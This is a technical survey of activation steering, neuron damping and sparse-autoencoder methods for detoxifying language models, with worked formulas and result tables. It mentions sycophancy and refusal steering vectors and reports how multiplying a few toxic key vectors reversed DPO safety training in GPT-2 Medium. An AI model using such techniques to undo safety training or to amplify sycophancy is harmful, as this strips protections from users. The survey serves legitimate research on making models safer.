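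In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023, cited in many later papers as Rimsky et al.) used hundreds of pairs of texts instead of one. They argue that a vector from one pair does not work consistently across behaviours and prompts. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter for the behaviour and the other with the letter for its opposite. For each pair, they take the difference between the hidden states at the answer letter. Because the two texts differ by a single token, most unrelated differences cancel. They then average the results across all pairs and add this vector at every position after the user's prompt.

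They tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but not toxicity. On the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the refusal vector raised the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56. The sycophancy vector was less reliable. Subtracting it lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability slightly, to 0.60.

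### Toxification reversal

*Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) combines vector arithmetic with the idea behind self-debiasing to reduce toxicity. The method computes a new direction at each token by comparing how the model processes the same text after a prefix describing it as toxic and after one describing it as polite.

The method works on attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers with 20 heads each, so there are 720 heads to adjust. For every new token, the program runs the model on the two prefixed versions of the text and subtracts each head's output after the polite prefix from its output after the toxic one. The difference, Δ, is the direction in which the toxic prefix pushes that head. The program then runs the model on the original text and changes each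 head's output, o, at the last position to

o′ = o − s × Δ, with s = (1 + ‖Δ‖)^0.4 × (1 + max(0, c))^0.6

Here ‖Δ‖ is the length of Δ, and c is the cosine similarity between o and the head's output at the end of the toxic prefix. The multiplier s is therefore larger for heads that react strongly to the prefix and for heads whose output already resembles the toxic one. If ‖Δ‖ = 1 and c = 0.5, s is 1.68. If ‖Δ‖ = 0.1 and c is negative, s is 1.04. The program then rescales the outputs of each layer's heads to their original combined length, which keeps them in the range that the rest of the model normally receives.

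Leong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Large with 25 continuations per prompt. They graded the texts with their own classifier, trained on the part of RealToxicityPrompts not used for testing. For non-toxic prompts, toxicity probability fell from 38.2% to 17.5% and perplexity rose from 11.3 to 13.1. For toxic prompts, toxicity probability fell from 84.2% to 62.5%. Self-debiasing, which penalises individual tokens, used the same toxic prefix and λ = 100. It lowered toxicity probability on the non-toxic prompts to 20.3% but raised perplexity to 21.1, so subtracting hidden states preserved fluency much better.

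DExperts did better on the automatic measure, with a toxicity probability of 10.0% on non-toxic prompts and a perplexity of 12.6. But in 50 comparisons of the two methods, human raters judged toxification reversal less toxic in 18.8% of their ratings, DExperts less toxic in 9.4%, and the two equal in the rest. Leong and colleagues suspect that the helpers in DExperts and GeDi learned patterns similar to those in the grading classifier, which would make both methods' scores look better than they should. That is plausible, but 50 comparisons with mostly tied ratings and only fair agreement between raters are not enough to tell whether it is true.

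Leong and colleagues traced the effect of toxification reversal through the model's layers, using the prompt "Put your hand in my face and I'm going to". They chose 14 violent or otherwise toxic verbs that could come next and applied the output step to each layer's hidden states to see how likely those verbs were. In the unsteered model, the verbs' combined probability approached 100% at layer 24 and was above 20% at the last layer. With toxification reversal, it was close to zero from about layer 16 onwards.

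### DeStein

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *DESTEIN*, also adjusted attention heads, but they computed the vectors in advance, so each token needs only one run of the model. They built the pairs from the base model's own toxic output:

1. GPT-2 Large generated 10,000 texts without a prompt, and Li and colleagues kept the 500 that Perspective scored as most toxic.
2. GPT-4 rewrote each of these texts in polite language with the same meaning.
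3. A filter kept pairs whose two texts were about equally likely, because otherwise the vector might represent fluency as well as toxicity.
4. Li and colleagues put a prefix that announces toxic or non-toxic text before each version.

They computed a difference in means for every attention head from 20 random pairs. They also trained a small linear classifier, known as a probe, on each head's outputs to tell toxic texts from non-toxic ones. The program multiplies each head's vector by α and by the probe's accuracy. If α is 0.38 and a probe is right 90% of the time, the program adds 0.34 times the vector. If the probe does no better than chance (50%), it adds 0.19 times the vector.

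The table shows results on RealToxicityPrompts, with the unsteered value first. Half of the prompts were toxic, so unsteered toxicity is higher than it would be with only non-toxic prompts. Toxicity scores come from Perspective, and perplexities come from a somewhat larger model in the same family.

| Base model | Toxicity probability | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.567 → 0.061 | 0.557 → 0.203 | 27.3 → 37.8 |
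| GPT-2 XL | 0.590 → 0.160 | 0.560 → 0.322 | 18.1 → 25.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.550 → 0.170 | 0.539 → 0.296 | 17.7 → 29.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.560 → 0.190 | 0.543 → 0.353 | 17.0 → 20.3 |
| MPT-7B | 0.500 → 0.157 | 0.506 → 0.291 | 14.0 → 17.7 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.661 → 0.382 | 0.622 → 0.437 | 16.1 → 33.3 |

DeStein cut toxicity probability by 89% on GPT-2 Large and by about two thirds or more on four of the other models, but by only 42% on OPT, where perplexity doubled. In the same tests, toxification reversal worked poorly on larger models. On Llama-2-7B, it lowered toxicity probability to 0.318 but raised perplexity to 84. Li and colleagues adjusted its settings only slightly for the larger models, so better tuning might have helped.

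On GPT-2 Large, DeStein also beat DExperts, which reached a toxicity probability of 0.089 with a perplexity of 74. That perplexity is suspiciously high, at almost three times the unsteered value. DExperts raised perplexity by only 27% in Liu and colleagues' original test and by 11% in Leong and colleagues' test, so DeStein's fluency advantage may come from an unfavourable DExperts setup.

Li and colleagues tested variations of their method on 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic prompts. Giving all heads the same weight left toxicity probability at 0.04 and perplexity at 39.4, so weighting heads by probe accuracy made almost no difference. Steering the feed-forward outputs instead of the attention heads had a far larger effect, with toxicity probability at 0.26 and perplexity at 148.

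### Steering at the output embeddings

*LM-Steer* is the name of a method from *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023), which makes a linear change to the token vectors that produce the logits. In general, such a change replaces each token vector uᵢ with uᵢ + εWuᵢ, where W is a learned matrix and ε sets the strength. The new logit is

h · (uᵢ + εWuᵢ) = (h + εWᵀh) · uᵢ

As the right-hand side shows, this is the same as leaving the token vectors unchanged and adding εWᵀh to the final hidden state. Unlike αv, this addition depends on h. Suppose Wᵀ turns (h₁, h₂) into (−h₁, 0), and ε is 0.5. In the two-token example, the state (2, 1) becomes (1, 1), and the toxic token's probability drops from 73% to 50%. The state (0, 1) stays the same.

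The paper reports that LM-Steer matches or beats other detoxification methods. It also reports that a user can vary the method's strength continuously, combine several changes and transfer a change to another model. The paper acknowledges that the method mainly controls wording, because it works on word embeddings. The method cannot control persuasive techniques that depend on reasoning, for instance.

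### Changing both hidden states and logits

In *SAFEINFER*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) combined a steering vector with a contrast between models. As with DSCD, the goal was to stop chat models from answering harmful requests, but the experiment is informative because it tests each part separately.

About 100 prompts each contain ten harmful questions with safe answers, followed by a new question. The program averages the output of each selected attention head over these prompts and sums the averages to get the vector. It then adds half of this vector to the hidden state at layer 9. The program doesn't subtract an average for toxic examples, so the vector may also represent other features of the prompts' examples, such as their question-and-answer format.

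For the second part, Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the base model on about 100 pairs of harmful questions and answers. At each step, the program takes the higher of the two models' probabilities for each token and rescales these values to sum to 1. It then subtracts 0.99 times the result from the steered model's predictions. A token loses the most, relative to its original score, when the harmful copy gives it a higher probability than the base model does.

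GPT-4 judged the answers on six sets of harmful questions. The table gives unweighted averages of the six rates of harmful answers.

| Base model | Unsteered | Vector only | Logits only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 59% | 56% | 35% | 32% |

Most of the improvement came from changing the logits. On Mistral, adding the vector had little effect on average, and on one of the six sets it raised the rate of harmful answers from 35% to 46%. Banerjee and colleagues also took the examples for both the logit change and the vector from that set, so the results on it may overstate how well the full method works. They did not test a vector built by subtracting harmful examples from safe ones, which might have done better.

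### Choosing the layer, positions and strength

Most studies find that steering works best somewhere in the middle of the model, although the exact layer varies. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector was most effective at layer 6 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. In Llama 2 Chat, Panickssery and colleagues found the strongest effects around layer 13 of 32 in the smaller model and layers 14 and 15 of 40 in the larger one. In Leong and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 Large, adjusting roughly the first 16 layers contributed little, and adjusting the middle and upper layers produced most of the effect.

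The behaviour has to be present in the hidden state before a vector can act on it. In Llama 2 Chat, the states for refusing and complying answers were still mixed at layer 9 but visibly separated at layer 10. Near the output, few layers remain to respond to the change. Panickssery and colleagues applied the vector from layer 13 at other layers of the smaller model and found that its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They searched for the best layer using only one multiplier, so a different multiplier might favour a different layer.

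Researchers agree less about where in the text to add the vector. Activation addition adds it at the beginning of the prompt, while contrastive activation addition adds it only at positions after the prompt. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), which extends the contrastive method to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, adds the vector at every position. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that using fewer, better-chosen positions might allow stronger steering before the text deteriorates.

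How far a given α moves the hidden state depends on the length of the vector it multiplies. An α of 0.5 with a vector of length 4 moves the state as far as an α of 2 with a vector of length 1. Operators therefore have to find a suitable value by trial for each model and vector. For DeStein on GPT-2 Large, α = 0.1 gave a toxicity probability of 0.33 and a perplexity of 27. At α = 0.3 the figures were 0.11 and 32, at 0.4 they were 0.04 and 39, and at 0.6 they were 0.01 and 66. By 0.4 nearly all the toxicity was gone, and raising α further mainly made the text less fluent.

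A fixed vector also changes texts that need no correction. DeStein raised GPT-2 Large's perplexity by 39% on both toxic and non-toxic prompts. Li and colleagues recommend adding a toxicity classifier to switch off steering for harmless text.

### Does toxicity have a single direction?

Steering vectors rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as roughly the same direction in its hidden states across many texts. Part of the evidence is causal, since Turner and colleagues argue that when adding a direction changes the output as expected, the later layers must be responding to it. A probe can only show that hidden states contain information about a concept, which the model might not use.

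The directions are also fairly stable. Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors from the base version of Llama 2 could steer the chat version, even though safety training had changed the model in between. DeStein needed only about 20 pairs of examples to find a toxicity direction. Its toxicity probability was 0.14 with five pairs, 0.05 with ten and 0.04 with twenty, and it did not improve with more. That so few pairs were enough suggests that different kinds of toxic text move the hidden state in related directions.

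But the direction is clearer in some parts of the model than in others. In GPT-2 Large, Li and colleagues found that one head in layer 23 separated toxic from non-toxic texts well, while the probe for a head in layer 12 did little better than guessing. They conclude that a difference in means is only meaningful where the two groups are linearly separable. Yet steering only the half of the heads with the lowest probe accuracy still gave an average maximum toxicity of 0.315, compared with 0.262 for the half with the highest and 0.557 without steering on the full test. So even heads that separate the texts poorly seem to be useful for steering.

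The direction also depends on the examples. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-2's own toxic texts with pairs from ParaDetox, an existing dataset of toxic sentences and polite rewrites, toxicity probability was 0.19 instead of 0.04. Part of this gap comes from weaker steering, because perplexity was also lower, at 32. At the same perplexity, the self-generated pairs gave 0.11. The remaining difference suggests that the two sets of pairs led to somewhat different directions, so averaging probably does not always recover one universal toxicity vector.

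One likely reason is that toxicity covers several kinds of text. Suppose insults shift the hidden state by (2, 0), threats shift it by (0, 2), and 90% of the toxic examples are insults. The average shift is then (1.8, 0.2). Subtracting it removes 90% of an insult's shift but only 10% of a threat's. It also moves threats by -1.8 along the insult axis, where they needed no correction.

Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, similarly argue that class averages mix in unrelated concepts and that a few tokens dominate them, so the vector may represent particular words more than the theme the texts share. They also cite earlier findings that steering vectors are highly sensitive to the tokens in a prompt, even when the prompt resembles the examples used to compute the vector.

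They address this by giving more weight to the examples that best express the concept. An influence function estimates how the model's preference for a toxic completion over a neutral one would change if a given example had more weight in training. Dixon and colleagues used these estimates to weight 2,000 toxic comments from a Jigsaw dataset. They then fitted a scale and a shift for each number in the hidden states, which is more flexible than adding one vector. The table shows the share of continuations that a language model judged toxic. TET (Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity) is another collection of prompts.

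| Base model and test | Unsteered | Equal weights | Influence weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Jigsaw | 34.4% | 9.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, RealToxicityPrompts | 10.7% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, TET | 21.9% | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Jigsaw | 26.8% | 10.1% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RealToxicityPrompts | 12.3% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TET | 22.4% | 11.5% | 9.7% |

Even with equally weighted examples, steering removed roughly half or more of the toxic continuations in every test, so a direction learned from web comments carries over to other prompts. Weighting the examples by influence cut the remaining toxicity on Jigsaw by 81% for Gemma and 49% for Llama, but by only 12% to 17% on the other two collections. The influence weights may therefore have fitted the direction partly to Jigsaw's kind of comment, and not only to toxicity in general.

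Dixon and colleagues also checked whether the most influential comments were those furthest along a difference-in-means direction. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.32 (1 would mean identical rankings). A comment can therefore lie far along that direction without being a good example of toxicity, at least as measured by influence functions. If toxicity consists of several partly separate features, an alternative to improving the average is to look for each feature individually, as methods based on sparse autoencoders do.

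## Turning down neurons and sparse features linked to toxicity

A single steering vector averages over several kinds of toxicity and changes the hidden state even when the model is not about to produce toxic text. Acting on smaller parts of the model might avoid both problems. Turning down a part that is active only when toxic text is likely should leave other text unchanged. Researchers have tried this with neurons, the units a model already has, and with sparse features, which a second network extracts from the hidden states.

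### How one neuron adds to toxic text

The feed-forward part of each layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron has a key vector kᵢ, which determines when it responds, and a value vector vᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream. For a hidden state x, the feed-forward output is

Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

In GPT-2, the function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into values close to zero. Suppose a neuron's key is (1, 0). For the state (3, 1), the dot product with the key is 3, and the neuron adds about 3v. For (−3, 1), it adds almost nothing. Halving the neuron's output therefore removes about 1.5v in the first case and almost nothing in the second, whereas a fixed steering vector would change both states by the same amount.

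Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for toxic value vectors among the 98,304 in GPT-2 Medium. They trained a linear probe to recognise toxic Jigsaw comments from the last layer's hidden states, and it reached 94% accuracy. They then selected the value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Multiplying a value vector by the token vectors shows which tokens it promotes. One vector in layer 19 promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". Another, in layer 12, promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace" and "coward". Different neurons seem to specialise in different kinds of abuse.

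To test whether these vectors affect toxicity, Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of one vector from the last layer's hidden state while GPT-2 continued the 1,199 challenging prompts. Average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.305 with the layer 19 vector, to 0.268 with the main direction shared by 128 toxic value vectors, and to 0.245 with the probe's direction. All three raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by about the same amount, from 21.7 to between 23.3 and 23.6, so the broader directions worked better than a single neuron's vector. But they subtracted each vector at every token, whether or not the neuron was active, so the experiment didn't test the main attraction of acting on neurons, which is that the intervention can apply only when the neuron is active.

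### AurA: damping neurons in proportion

AurA, introduced in *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024), acts on neurons' responses. It treats every neuron as a small toxicity classifier. Suau and colleagues ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Jigsaw comments through the model and recorded each neuron's highest response to each comment. They then computed the neuron's AUROC, the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher response than a random non-toxic one. A neuron that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

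During generation, a neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 has its response z, measured before σ, replaced with

z′ = αz, where α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)

Suppose a neuron's highest responses are 3 and 1.5 for two toxic comments and 2 and 1 for two non-toxic ones. The toxic comment has the higher response in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75 and α is 0.5. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.9 keeps a fifth of its response. The method has no steering strength to tune. An operator can multiply α into the weights once instead of applying it at every token, but this changes the stored model.

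Gradual damping matters because toxicity is spread over so many neurons. Suau and colleagues counted every output of the feed-forward layers as a neuron, which gives about 655,000 for the 2023 model MPT-7B. Zeroing the best-chosen group of neurons reduced MPT-7B's toxicity only 1.1-fold, and zeroing every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 pushed perplexity above 1,000. AurA instead damped each neuron in that larger group according to its AUROC, which reduced toxicity 1.8-fold and raised perplexity by 0.34. Halving the responses of a well-chosen group reduced toxicity more, by 2.3-fold, but raised perplexity by 0.92 and required a search for both the group's size and the damping factor. Damping random neurons raised perplexity and barely changed toxicity, so the AUROC does identify neurons that contribute to toxic text.

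The table compares AurA with zeroing on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per prompt. A RoBERTa-based classifier scores toxicity instead of Perspective. Each cell gives the values without steering, with zeroing and with AurA. The zeroing results use the number of neurons that lowered toxicity most while raising perplexity by less than 2. TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

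| Base model | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 28% / 24% / 18% | 75% / 75% / 68% | 29.1 / 28.9 / 28.1 | 6% / 6% / 5% |
| MPT-7B | 23% / 20% / 9% | 70% / 64% / 53% | 6.0 / 6.0 / 6.3 | 28% / 28% / 18% |
| Falcon-7B | 29% / 24% / 9% | 74% / 72% / 52% | 9.0 / 9.0 / 9.5 | 38% / 38% / 23% |
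| Llama-2-7B | 28% / 4% / 12% | 75% / 47% / 57% | 6.0 / 7.9 / 8.0 | 49% / 32% / 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 28% / 4% / 9% | 74% / 34% / 49% | 6.2 / 6.8 / 7.0 | 59% / 53% / 57% |

AurA reduced toxicity on every model, but on Llama 2 and Mistral, zeroing the neurons reduced it more and also lowered TriviaQA accuracy more. Suau and colleagues point out that these two models have a different kind of feed-forward layer, SwiGLU, in which each unit multiplies two responses together. Llama 3 and Qwen3 also use SwiGLU, so AurA's clear lead on the older models may not extend to them.

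Perplexity does not capture all of the damage. Falcon-7B's perplexity rose by only half a point, but its TriviaQA score fell by 15.5 points. Suau and colleagues attribute at least half of this drop to longer answers that are marked wrong, such as "The Orioles come from Baltimore" instead of "Baltimore". But when they count such answers as correct, the score still falls by about 9 points, so wordiness explains slightly less than half of the drop.

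Human raters compared continuations with and without AurA for 100 prompts on each of seven models. On average, they judged AurA's text less toxic in 35% of comparisons and more toxic in 14%, but less coherent with the prompt in 32% and more coherent in 14%. On Llama 2, they judged AurA's text less coherent in half of the comparisons.

### Toxic vectors that survive preference training

Developers often make a model less toxic by training it on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. Lee and colleagues examined what this does to the toxic neurons. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. To make each pair, they had GPT-2 Medium continue a Wikipedia sentence normally for the preferred text, then again with PPLM steering it towards toxicity for the rejected one. DPO reduced average toxicity on the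 challenging prompts from 0.453 to 0.208.

The toxic value vectors were still there, and every set of weights, including the toxic keys and values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The toxic neurons responded less strongly because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to move the hidden state away from those neurons' keys.

Because the vectors remained, Lee and colleagues could undo the training by multiplying just seven toxic key vectors by 10. This brought toxicity back to 0.458, while perplexity stayed at 23.3. For example, if a hidden state's dot product with a key is 0.3, the neuron adds 0.19 times its value vector. Multiplying the key by 10 raises the dot product to 3, so the neuron adds about 3 times its value vector.

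The experiment shows that a model can stop producing toxic text while keeping the components that produce it. But it covers only one small model from 2019 and one training procedure, so it doesn't establish that the same is true of current chat models.

AurA lowered the toxicity probability of Falcon-7B-Instruct, an instruction-trained model, from 38.5% to 17.5%. When Suau and colleagues instructed the model not to say anything nice, toxicity probability rose to 68.4%, and AurA reduced it to 27.2%. AurA had little effect when they asked for text in the style of a combative, unethical and foolish person, lowering toxicity probability only from 76.7% to 69.7%. They suspect that the Jigsaw comments didn't contain enough examples of foolish or unethical text to identify the neurons involved.

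### Scaling whole feed-forward and attention blocks

In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) used neuron activations to find toxic blocks, each being the attention or feed-forward part of one layer, and then scaled the whole output of each selected block. For each block, they added up the absolute differences between the neurons' average activations on toxic and neutral prompts, and they counted the blocks with the largest totals as toxic. This score also favours blocks with larger activations in general, so a high total doesn't prove that a block causes toxicity.

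They compared three ways of suppressing the selected blocks, where s is the chosen strength:

- Deactivation multiplies a block's output by 1 − s.
- Damping multiplies it by 1 − s/2.
- Adaptive scaling multiplies it by 1 − s × c/c_max, where c is the share of the block's total difference that comes from its most affected 10% of neurons, and c_max is the highest such share among the selected blocks.

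A lower limit keeps the multiplier above zero. The table shows perplexity before and after each intervention for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from ParaDetox.

| Strategy | Feed-forward blocks | Attention blocks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivation | 13.0 → 135.4 | 12.0 → 11.4 | 12.6 → 56.7 |
| Damping | 13.0 → 21.9 | 11.8 → 10.8 | 10.8 → 15.7 |
| Adaptive | 13.6 → 139.3 | 9.3 → 10.1 | 12.3 → 45.6 |

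Both adaptive scaling and deactivating feed-forward blocks raised perplexity tenfold, although Beniwal and Singh write that adaptive scaling reliably avoids this failure. The scaling formula may explain the increase. If the shares are 0.40, 0.38 and 0.36 and s is 0.8, the multipliers are 0.20, 0.24 and 0.28, which nearly deactivates all three blocks. On RealToxicityPrompts, by contrast, none of the nine settings raised Llama's perplexity by more than 2 points.

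Attention was not a safer target in general. On ParaDetox, deactivating attention blocks raised perplexity from 8.7 to 30.7 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 8.6 to 18.3 for TinyLlama, while deactivating feed-forward blocks raised neither model's perplexity. Smaller changes in these results mean little, because Gemma 2 2B's perplexity on ParaDetox ranges from 7.7 to 32.5 between runs even without steering.

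It's also unclear whether the gentle attention settings reduced toxicity. For scaling, Beniwal and Singh report only an average reduction of 25% for deactivation and damping across models. In a separate experiment, they edited the weights permanently and graded the output with two safety classifiers, PolyGuard and Llama Guard. On Llama 3.2 3B, editing feed-forward weights lowered the share of outputs that PolyGuard flagged from 37.8% to 32.2%, while perplexity rose from 22.2 to 24.8. Editing attention weights raised the share flagged by PolyGuard by 3.6 percentage points, although the Llama Guard results improved. The attention blocks may therefore be easy to alter without damage partly because altering them does little to reduce toxicity.

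Their most extreme edit lowered the share of Llama's outputs flagged as toxic from 39.8% to zero, but it also raised perplexity to 9,297. A toxicity score needs a fluency score beside it because, as here, the classifier may flag nothing when the model no longer produces coherent text.

### What a sparse autoencoder adds

Individual neurons are awkward units because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It converts a hidden state x into a much longer list of numbers, a, and then rebuilds the state from that list:

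a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Each number in a is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction, d. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the number of active features, so that only a few features are active for each state. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one recognisable concept.

To change feature j from its current activation aⱼ to a new value c, the program adds (c − aⱼ)dⱼ to the reconstruction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also add back the part of the state that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The result is

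x′ = x + (c − aⱼ)dⱼ

Steering a feature is therefore the same operation as adding a steering vector. The direction comes from the autoencoder rather than from a difference in means, and the size of the step can depend on the feature's current activation.

### Detoxification with sparse features

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, applied this to GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, using existing autoencoders with about 25,000 and 16,000 features. To find toxic features, they fed in a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory words and noted which features responded to the most tokens. They then read descriptions of these features on Neuronpedia, a public database, and discarded the irrelevant features, leaving three to eight per layer. Choosing features by their strongest activation instead gave worse results.

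The simplest intervention, ablation, sets the toxic features to zero. Steering goes further by subtracting a feature's direction multiplied by the steering strength and by the highest activation the feature reached on the autoencoder's training data. Suppose that maximum is 40 and the feature's activation on the current token is 5. Ablation removes 5d, while steering with a strength of 0.5 removes 20d and pushes the state well past zero. Goyal and colleagues tested three tiers of steering:

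- Constant steering subtracts one feature's direction at every token of every text. They tried the features one at a time and reported the best, which slightly flatters the result.
- Per-input steering acts on the whole text, but only if at least one token activates a toxic feature above a threshold of 0.1. It uses the most strongly activated feature.
- Per-token steering acts only on the tokens that activate toxic features, and subtracts the directions of all the features that those tokens activate.

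They measured average Detoxify scores on the 1,199 challenging prompts, with the model always choosing the most probable token, and had GPT-4o mini rate the fluency of 250 continuations. On GPT-2 Small, ablation lowered toxicity by about 0.14. Constant steering in layer 5 brought toxicity close to zero at strengths of 2.0 and 2.5, but from 1.5 upwards almost all the text was incoherent. As with the extreme weight edit, much of the apparent success came from meaningless text. Per-input and per-token steering kept more of the text at least partly fluent but reduced toxicity less. Per-token steering left toxicity 0.05 to 0.12 higher than per-input steering did.

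The results on Gemma were much better. Ablation lowered toxicity by only 0.05 to 0.08, but constant steering at a strength of 2.5 reduced it to 0.11 in both layers tested, and fluency hardly changed. At strengths of 1.5 and above, constant steering beat all five alternatives, including DPO, fine-tuning, LM-Steer and a prompt asking for non-toxic text. Per-token steering in layer 20 did about as well, while per-input steering in that layer produced noticeably more incoherent text at a strength of 2.5. Goyal and colleagues suggest that Gemma tolerates steering better because it is larger or because its autoencoder uses a different activation function, but their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

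Scores on seven standard tests of general ability hardly changed for either model. Under constant steering at 2.5, the largest loss on any one test was about 6% for GPT-2 and 2% for Gemma. This is surprising for GPT-2, which could no longer write a coherent sentence at that strength. Its scores probably changed little because such tests compare the probabilities of ready-made answers and don't require the model to write anything. Goyal and colleagues similarly conclude that the model kept its knowledge but could not easily replace the suppressed tokens.

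They also asked the instruction-trained Gemma about the history of swear words and the harm done by slurs. With per-token steering, it still gave informative answers, though some of the offensive words were censored or garbled. They judged these answers by reading them, without a score.

### Do smaller parts give cleaner control?

An autoencoder with more features does not always detoxify better. When Goyal and colleagues replaced Gemma's 16,000-feature autoencoder with one that had 65,000, average toxicity after steering was 0.062 higher. The larger autoencoder had split the broad toxic features into narrower ones, so subtracting any one of them addressed less of the toxicity. Adding the narrow features together made the direction broader again and reduced the gap to 0.01. This fits the finding in GPT-2 Medium that the probe's direction worked better than a single neuron's.

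*AxBench* (2025) gives another reason for doubt. In this benchmark, a language model must include a given concept, such as baseball, in its answers. GPT-4o rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. Simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders on this test, and prompting did best.

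Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the autoencoders did badly because the benchmark used poorly chosen features. They selected features for Gemma 2 9B by matching activations to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, and kept only those that scored well on a measure of their effect on the model's output. They also set the strength separately for each feature. With these changes, sparse features came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, but still trailed prompting. They add that prompting has an unfair advantage, since developers trained the model to follow instructions.

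That may explain why prompting did best on *AxBench* but worse than sparse features in the detoxification experiment, where the safety prompt was given to base versions of GPT-2 and Gemma that had no instruction training. The benchmark also requires the model to write about a specific topic, whereas detoxification only requires it to avoid toxic text.

Neither Suau and colleagues nor Goyal and colleagues compared their method with a difference-in-means vector, so it is unclear whether neurons or sparse features detoxify better than this simpler direction. Sparse features let an operator inspect what a direction responds to before using it. But a feature that recognises swear words in the input may not be the one that makes the model write them, and Goyal and colleagues chose their features by how they responded to a list of such words. A natural next test would be to screen toxic features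 by their effect on the output, as Jørgensen and Hansen did for topics.

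## Making the intervention depend on the current text

A fixed steering vector also changes hidden states that were already harmless, and DeStein made text less fluent even after non-toxic prompts. Harmless text has little toxicity to remove, but the vector still moves its hidden states away from the values that later layers normally receive. Lowering the steering strength to protect harmless text also weakens the effect on toxic text.

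Newer methods are designed to avoid this compromise. Some replace the vector with a map, so that the size or direction of the change depends on the hidden state. Others keep the vector and add a gate, a rule that determines at which tokens, layers or dimensions to apply it.

### Fitting a map from toxic to neutral states

Linear-AcT, which Rodriguez and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns an affine map, which multiplies an activation by a slope and adds a constant. The map comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving everything as little as possible. Let m₁ and s₁ be the mean and standard deviation of one number in the hidden state over toxic texts, and m₂ and s₂ the same for neutral texts. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the optimal map is

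T(a) = m₂ + (s₂ / s₁)(a − m₁)

Suppose the toxic activations have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the neutral ones have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Then T(a) = 1 + 0.5(a − 4) = 0.5a − 1. Toxic activations of 6 and 2 become 2 and 0, which are typical neutral values. Using the difference-in-means vector would subtract 3 from both, giving 3 and −1, and leave the spread twice as wide as in neutral text.

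A neutral activation of 1 should stay where it is, but the map moves it to −0.5. The vector would move it further, to −2. Still, the map treats every activation as if it came from a toxic text, and it leaves only the value −2 unchanged. Reducing the strength doesn't solve the problem. Moving each activation only halfway to its mapped value turns the toxic 6 into 4 and the neutral 1 into 0.25, which halves both the correction to the toxic activation and the error in the neutral one.

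### Feedback across layers

Steering an early layer changes the states that later layers receive. An operator can account for this by fitting the steering one layer at a time, in order, and measuring the gap between toxic and neutral texts at each layer after steering all earlier layers. Mean-AcT does this with a constant shift at each layer, and Linear-AcT can do it with an affine map.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, compare this procedure with a thermostat-like controller that responds only to the current error. Such a controller usually leaves a small error in place, because something keeps pushing the system away from the target. In a language model, each layer can restore part of the toxic difference that steering has just removed. Their method, PID steering, borrows the standard engineering remedy, the proportional–integral–derivative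 controller. With r(k) as the remaining gap at layer k, the vector for that layer is

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i Σⱼ r(j) + K_d [r(k) − r(k − 1)]

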